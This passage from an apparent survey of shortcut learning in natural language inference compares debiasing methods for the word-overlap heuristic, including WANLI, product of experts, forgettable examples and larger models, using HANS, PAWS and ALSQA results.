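4. Two crowdworkers judged each remaining pair. They chose the label and could revise or reject the text.

The result was 107,885 pairs, of which only 3.5% had been revised. In one pair, the premise is an instruction to leave a park by the southern entrance and follow an avenue south. The hypothesis is identical except that "southern" becomes "northern" and "south" becomes "north", and the label is "contradiction".

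RoBERTa-large scored 89.3% on HANS after training on WANLI and 78.1% after training on MNLI, which is about four times as large. Training on both gave 82.0%, worse than WANLI alone, possibly because adding MNLI reintroduced the link between overlap and entailment. Liu and colleagues point instead to MNLI's many easy examples. They did not test the steps of their method separately because each test would have required a new dataset. They also did not select WANLI's pairs by overlap, so the HANS results don't show that controlling overlap caused the improvement.

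The team checked WANLI for new shortcuts. With the labels balanced, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large subset of MNLI. But a classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing. MNLI can't have this problem, because each of its premises comes with all three labels. Some ordinary words, including "second" and "was", also predicted labels in WANLI for no obvious reason.

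### Controlling overlap in newer datasets

Recent datasets, mostly meant for testing, are designed to control such cues from the start. Chomphooyod and colleagues filtered and rewrote examples in SEA-NLI to make overlap less predictive of the label. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) presents HEntailment, a Hebrew dataset whose contradictions are edited versions of entailed hypotheses, so hypotheses with either label should have similar overlap with the premise. The team dropped six editing rules, including one that negates the verb, because a classifier could spot the resulting contradictions from the hypothesis alone.

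That check can't detect an overlap cue, because doing so requires both texts. HEntailment's neutral pairs combine a premise with a hypothesis written for a different document, so they probably share few words, and a model could recognise many of them by their low overlap. An overlap-only baseline would show how serious this problem is.

Matching the overlap exactly can still leave other cues. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a test set in which the entailed and non-entailed hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise. The non-entailed hypothesis is designed to mislead a model that uses the subsequence rule, because its noun comes directly before the verb in the premise. A model trained on these pairs could learn the opposite rule, to reject any hypothesis that copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. Adding entailed pairs that also copy such a stretch would prevent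 this.

*MERGE* (2025) can help check whether a model has learned only the words used in the added training examples. It automatically replaces expressions in existing inference problems while preserving the sentence structure, the word overlap and the reasoning needed. If a retrained model does well on the added counterexamples but fails when only the vocabulary changes, it has learned something narrower than the intended inference.

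## Reducing the shortcut by changing the training method or the model size

Researchers can also try to reduce reliance on shortcuts without changing the training data. They can give less weight to examples that can be answered correctly with a shortcut, train again on the hard examples, train for longer or start with a larger model.

### Product of experts

A *product of experts* combines two models during training. A weak model learns the shortcut, so the main model gains little by repeating it. For each label, the combined prediction is

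$$p = \text{softmax}(\log p_{\text{weak}} + \log p_{\text{main}})$$

Product-of-experts training multiplies the probabilities from a main model and a weak model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to reduce the loss of this combined prediction. At test time, the main model answers alone.

Suppose a pair has full overlap and the only labels are entailment and non-entailment. The weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and the main model is undecided at 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 for entailment and 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The table also shows the push on the main model, which is how strongly training raises its score for the correct label and equals 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.

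| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined | Push, main model alone | Push, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Non-entailment | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the weak model, a counterexample changes the main model nine times as much as an entailed pair does. If nine in ten such pairs are entailed, close to the 89% in MNLI, the two effects cancel. Training then no longer pushes the main model towards either label because of overlap, and the model can reduce the loss only by using other features. But overlap is real evidence of entailment in ordinary text, so the main model also loses some useful information.

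In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) compare three kinds of weak model: one given only features such as word overlap, a very small language model called TinyBERT, and a full-size BERT trained on a small part of the data. Only the first requires the researcher to know the shortcut in advance. The other two may also learn useful things about meaning, and training then does less to teach these to the main model. Training a second model also takes extra computing time (*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, 2026).

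A related method, *debiased focal loss*, multiplies the main model's loss by (1 − *p*)^*γ*, where *p* is the weak model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, *γ* = 1 gives weights of 0.1 to an entailed pair and 0.9 to a counterexample, so the two groups again count equally if nine in ten pairs are entailed. With *γ* = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, so the counterexamples together count nine times as much as the entailed pairs. A large *γ* could therefore teach the model to label pairs with full overlap as not entailed.

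### Training again on forgotten examples

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) looks for counterexamples without specifying a shortcut. It calls an example forgettable if a model labels it correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never labels it correctly. To find these in MNLI, the researchers trained a simple network that averages the word representations in each sentence and so ignores word order. After five passes through the data, 63,390 of the 392,703 pairs were forgettable.

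The usual link between overlap and label is reversed in the forgotten pairs. Across MNLI, the average Jaccard index is 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the forgotten pairs, it is 0.26 for entailed pairs and 0.30 for the others.

The team fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three passes, then on the forgotten pairs alone for three more at a lower learning rate. Its HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second stage on the same number of random pairs raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of pairs rather than the extra training.

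The method also needs the first stage. When the team trained BERT only on the 17,748 pairs that BERT itself had forgotten, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS. When they trained it on the same number of random pairs instead, it scored 74.7% and 50.8%.

Part of the gain on HANS may come from a change in how readily BERT answers "entailment". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that the original BERT could already separate entailed HANS pairs from the others to some extent, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. After the second stage, the best threshold was the usual 0.5. A fairer comparison would use each model's best threshold. Raising the threshold for every pair isn't a practical fix, though, because the model would also reject more correct paraphrases with little overlap.

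The PAWS results leave the same doubt. The second stage raised BERT's accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, but a model that always predicted "different" would score roughly 70%. The method also did not improve results on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, which include adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis.

### What the methods gain and lose

Rajaee and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning for three passes with three alternatives: fine-tuning for 20 passes, adding a second stage of fine-tuning on forgotten examples, and using a product of experts with TinyBERT as the weak model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the HANS scores.

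| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, counterexamples | HANS average | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 64 | 69 |
| BERT, 20 passes | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 66 | 66 |
| BERT, forgotten examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 74 | 36 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 67 | 9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73 | 50 |
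| RoBERTa, 20 passes | 86.9 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 73 | 50 |
| RoBERTa, forgotten examples | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 79 | 18 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 75 | 8 |

The product of experts nearly closed BERT's heuristic gap, but mostly by making BERT label more pairs as not entailed, both counterexamples and entailed pairs. BERT gained 33 points on the counterexamples and lost 27 on the entailed pairs, so its average rose by only 3. Training on the forgotten examples left a larger gap but made BERT much better at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs, and its average rose by 10 points.

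The product of experts did best on WANLI, the dataset of generated pairs with human labels. It raised BERT's accuracy there from 56.9% to 71.6%, while the forgotten examples raised it to 59.0%. TinyBERT probably learns other shortcuts besides overlap, so the method may have reduced several at once. Some of the gain could also come from rejecting more pairs, and separate scores for each label would show whether it does.

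The 4-point loss on MNLI is avoidable. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cite another team's product-of-experts model, which scored 84.0% on MNLI and 66.5% on HANS. The difference may come from the weak model, because a weak model that learns more about the task leaves less for the main model to learn.

None of the three methods fixed the reverse overlap bias. On SNLI pairs with full overlap, they made the models better at rejecting false hypotheses. The product of experts helped most, but it also made BERT reject more of the true ones. On entailed pairs with few shared words, the models did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

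In principle, a product of experts could reduce this bias too. If the weak model predicts non-entailment whenever overlap is low, entailed pairs with low overlap will have a large effect on the main model's training. TinyBERT may not have learned to predict this strongly enough. Or the pairs may be hard because they require knowledge that the main model lacks, which reweighting the training examples cannot supply. Repeating the test with a weak model that is given only the overlap score would help distinguish these explanations.

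### Whether a debiased model still detects overlap

A model could pass HANS because it no longer detects that two sentences share their words, or because it detects this but no longer treats it as proof of entailment. To test this, Mendelson and Belinkov trained two simple classifiers on BERT's representations of sentence pairs. One had to identify pairs with full overlap, and the other had to identify pairs whose hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise.

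They measured how easily each classifier learned with description length, which Lovering and colleagues also used. They divided the number of bits needed when guessing by the number the classifier needed, and called this ratio *compression*. A compression of 1 means the classifier did no better than guessing, and a compression of 4 means it needed a quarter as many bits. The table shows the results for BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged over five runs, with accuracy in percent.

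| Training | Compression, overlap | HANS lexical overlap counterexamples | Compression, subsequence | HANS subsequence counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, weak model with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT trained alongside | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
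| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained alongside | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to detect, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. Strengthening the debiasing by raising *γ* in the focal loss from 1 to 4 had the same effect. On SNLI, two of the debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one, meaning overlap was harder to detect, but still did better on HANS. Across the eight MNLI models, the correlation between compression for overlap and improvement on HANS was only 0.36, so more debiasing tends to go with more detectable overlap, but one doesn't closely predict the other.

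Mendelson and Belinkov warn that good scores on a challenge set don't show that a model's representations are unbiased. They also say the extra information need not be harmful. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that BERT needs some of its word-matching heads to reject counterexamples.

Another possible explanation is that the model has learned to treat full overlap as evidence against entailment. Such a model would also need to detect overlap, and it would do better on counterexamples without getting better at judging entailment. BERT lost accuracy on entailed HANS pairs when Rajaee and colleagues trained it with product of experts, which suggests that this happens to some extent. The HANS scores in the table above cover only counterexamples, so they can't rule it out.

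### Larger models

Bandel and colleagues argue that a larger model and longer fine-tuning provide much of the benefit of debiasing methods. They fine-tuned each model six times and report the median. The table shows accuracy in percent on MNLI and on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, counterexamples | HANS average | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
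| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 53 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 55 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 91 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96 | 4.2 |

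RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS, with an average accuracy of 96%. Bandel and colleagues report a final gap of 4.2 points, although the two accuracies in the same row of their table differ by 7.2; both figures are small. Its MNLI score was only about 2 points higher than RoBERTa-base's, so the ordinary test again showed little of the difference between the models.

A small gap between the two accuracies doesn't mean that a model can tell entailed pairs from the others. BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, slightly below RoBERTa-base's 21.2, but its accuracy was 62.0% on entailed pairs and 43.5% on the others, an average of 53%. It went from accepting nearly every pair to accepting a little over half, and hardly improved at telling them apart. RoBERTa-base still accepted nearly all the entailed pairs and learned to reject most of the others.

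Size is probably not the only cause of the differences between BERT and RoBERTa, since RoBERTa also trained on about ten times as much text. Comparing two sizes of the same model is fairer. The large versions of both models did better than their base versions, both after one pass over the training data and after six.

Bandel and colleagues tested whether larger models have an advantage before fine-tuning. They sorted sentences from new Wikipedia articles by the probability three GPT-2 models assigned them, then measured the *perplexity* of BERT and RoBERTa, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the most probable sentences and 33% lower on the least probable ones. For BERT, the differences were 4% and 15%. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning rare patterns, including the few counterexamples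 in MNLI. The evidence is indirect, because the smaller models predicted the probable sentences well and had less room for improvement on them.

Size helped much less on PAWS. The best model in their comparison was the large version of ELECTRA, another pretrained model. After six training passes through the Quora question pairs, it correctly classified 93.7% of the PAWS pairs with the same meaning but only 42.0% of those with different meanings.

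### ALSQA, a test for question answering

Bandel and colleagues also built a test called ALSQA (Analyzing Lexically Similar QA) from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The task is to predict whether the passage answers each question. A model using the shortcut predicts that it does when the question and passage share many words.

They started with questions that had little overlap with their passages. Trained crowdworkers rewrote each question so that it shared more than 85% of its content words with the passage. The meaning had to stay the same, and an unanswerable question had to stay unanswerable for the same reason. For example, in one passage Edward the Confessor had made a man named Ralph an earl, and the unanswerable question is "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" The finished test has 365 questions, about half of them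 answerable.

The table shows results for three sizes of ELECTRA. The accuracies, in percent, are from after one pass through the training data.

| ELECTRA size | SQuAD 2.0 | ALSQA, answerable | ALSQA, unanswerable | Gap after one pass | Gap after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.3 | 89.5 | 31.4 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Base | 83.5 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Large | 90.3 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

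Larger models did much better on the unanswerable questions and no better on the answerable ones. But they also did much better on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, which wasn't true of the models tested on HANS. The small model may be bad at recognising unanswerable questions in general. Its accuracy on the same questions before the workers raised the overlap would show how many of its errors come from shared words.

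Longer training barely changed these gaps. When Bandel and colleagues instead trained models to select the answer itself, longer training shrank the gap of every ELECTRA model by 5 to 16 points but slightly widened the gaps of two RoBERTa models. Bandel and colleagues suggest that some models learn the shortcut and start to drop it during the first pass through the training data, before the earliest measurement in the table.

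### Why studies disagree about longer training

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) also recommend longer fine-tuning. Their BERT-base model stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes but kept improving on HANS until around the tenth. Rajaee and colleagues found almost no gain, but the three studies made different comparisons.

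| Study | Passes compared | Part of HANS | BERT-base, average over both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | An earlier team's result, against 20 | All | 53.8% to 62.5% |
| Rajaee and colleagues | 3 against 20 | All | 63.9% to 65.8% |
| Bandel and colleagues | 1 against 6 | Lexical overlap | 50% to 53% |

Rajaee and colleagues' model already scored higher after three passes than Tu and colleagues' model did after 20, so it had less room to improve. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' BERT also reached 62.9% after three passes. Some other difference in training must explain part of the improvement over the earlier 53.8%.

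The measured effect also depends on the test items. After 20 passes, Tu and colleagues' BERT scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap items, 59.1% on the constituent items and 52.7% on the subsequence items. Longer training seems to help mainly with lexical overlap, so a score for all of HANS understates that effect. Bandel and colleagues measured only the lexical overlap items, and they started from a model trained for one pass, when reliance on the shortcut was near its peak.

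These differences don't explain everything. Min and colleagues, who studied meaning graphs, used the same learning rate as Rajaee and colleagues and report that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improved its HANS accuracy in all their settings. A researcher should therefore measure the effect directly by saving the model after each pass and testing it on both labels for each rule. Choosing the version with the best MNLI score could mean stopping too early.

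### Why studies disagree about counterexamples

Tu and colleagues attribute the success of larger models and longer training to the few counterexamples in the training data. They counted 727 MNLI pairs with full overlap but no entailment, and 85% of these were of the lexical overlap kind. This would explain why models improve mostly on the lexical overlap part of HANS. During fine-tuning, BERT needed more than 15 passes over the training data to fit the high-overlap counterexamples almost perfectly, many more than it needed for other pairs.

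To test the explanation, they removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. After they had removed about 25,000 pairs, or 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

Rajaee and colleagues also removed counterexamples, but only from the forgotten examples used in the second stage of training, and concluded that counterexamples don't play the main role. Their models had already made three passes over all of MNLI, including the counterexamples. The table shows the models' HANS accuracy in percent.

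| Pairs removed from the second stage | BERT, entailed | BERT, counterexamples | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 55.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap | 93.2 | 50.3 | 92.1 | 66.1 |
| 6,350 non-entailed pairs with overlap of at least 0.8 | 93.5 | 51.1 | 95.9 | 60.8 |

The second stage had raised RoBERTa's accuracy on counterexamples from 48.2% to 69.7%. Removing the 6,350 pairs eliminated about two fifths of that gain, and about a fifth of BERT's gain. RoBERTa's overall HANS score hardly changed because it accepted more of the entailed pairs.

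Both results can be true. The models may need counterexamples at some point to learn the distinction, and other hard examples can then make them less likely to answer "entailment". Removing the counterexamples from both stages would test this. If the second stage still helped, Rajaee and colleagues' conclusion would have much stronger support.

How much data a model needs also depends on the kind of counterexample. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on samples of about 12,000 pairs from HANS and from PAWS. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS they struggled to reach 90% even with every pair. PAWS sentences are longer (about 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS) and have more complicated structures. So a few hundred counterexamples may be enough for HANS but far too few for PAWS.

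Training on several related datasets at once can help a model learn from the counterexamples in its training data. When Tu and colleagues added SNLI, Quora question pairs and PAWS to MNLI, BERT-base rose from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS, with most of the gain again on the lexical-overlap cases. RoBERTa-base didn't improve. With Quora pairs as the main task, the extra datasets raised BERT's PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of that gain disappeared when the team removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data.

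### Several shortcuts at once

Training a model to stop using overlap may expose its reliance on another cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this in a simplified setting where each cue adds to or subtracts from the score of the correct answer. Suppose the meaning of an entailed pair contributes 1.4, full overlap contributes 2.9, and a misleading "not" in the hypothesis subtracts 2.0. The total is 2.3, so the model answers correctly. If training removes the effect of overlap, the total falls to −0.6 and the model answers incorrectly, even though it has gained no new shortcut. This may partly explain why debiased models reject entailed HANS pairs that they used to accept.

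In the simplified model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. Alavi therefore recommends reporting accuracy for every group. In an experiment with BERT, training on 12 kinds of rewritten MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. An automatic search for shortcuts, based on the model's mistakes, found only stylistic features, such as sentence complexity, and did not detect word overlap.

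Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic method found the word-overlap shortcut. They had a language model propose patterns as short programs, which they could run on every training pair. They then formed equal-sized groups of examples for each combination of pattern and label, and used these groups to retrain only the last layer of the NLI model. This raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. The result is consistent with Mendelson and Belinkov's, since a retrained last layer can use the information about overlap differently without removing it.

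### Debiasing large language models

Most of these methods date from the time of BERT, and there is less evidence about larger models. Developers now often train language models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called *direct preference optimisation*. *C2PO* (2025) reports that models trained this way scored well above chance on MNLI but only about 50% on HANS. A variant that protects the worst-affected groups reduced bias in other tests but lowered a general-ability score from about 77% to 67%.

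Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would show whether these models labeled every HANS pair as entailed or guessed. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports such scores for another training method.

Some newer methods may work better on other shortcuts than on overlap. *DBR* (2025) describes most shortcuts as links between particular words and labels, and proposes masking selected words during training and aligning the model's predictions. For example, masking "not" can remove a cue for contradiction. But overlap is a relation between two texts, and any word can contribute to it, so such a method would have to mask many of the words the model needs to judge meaning.
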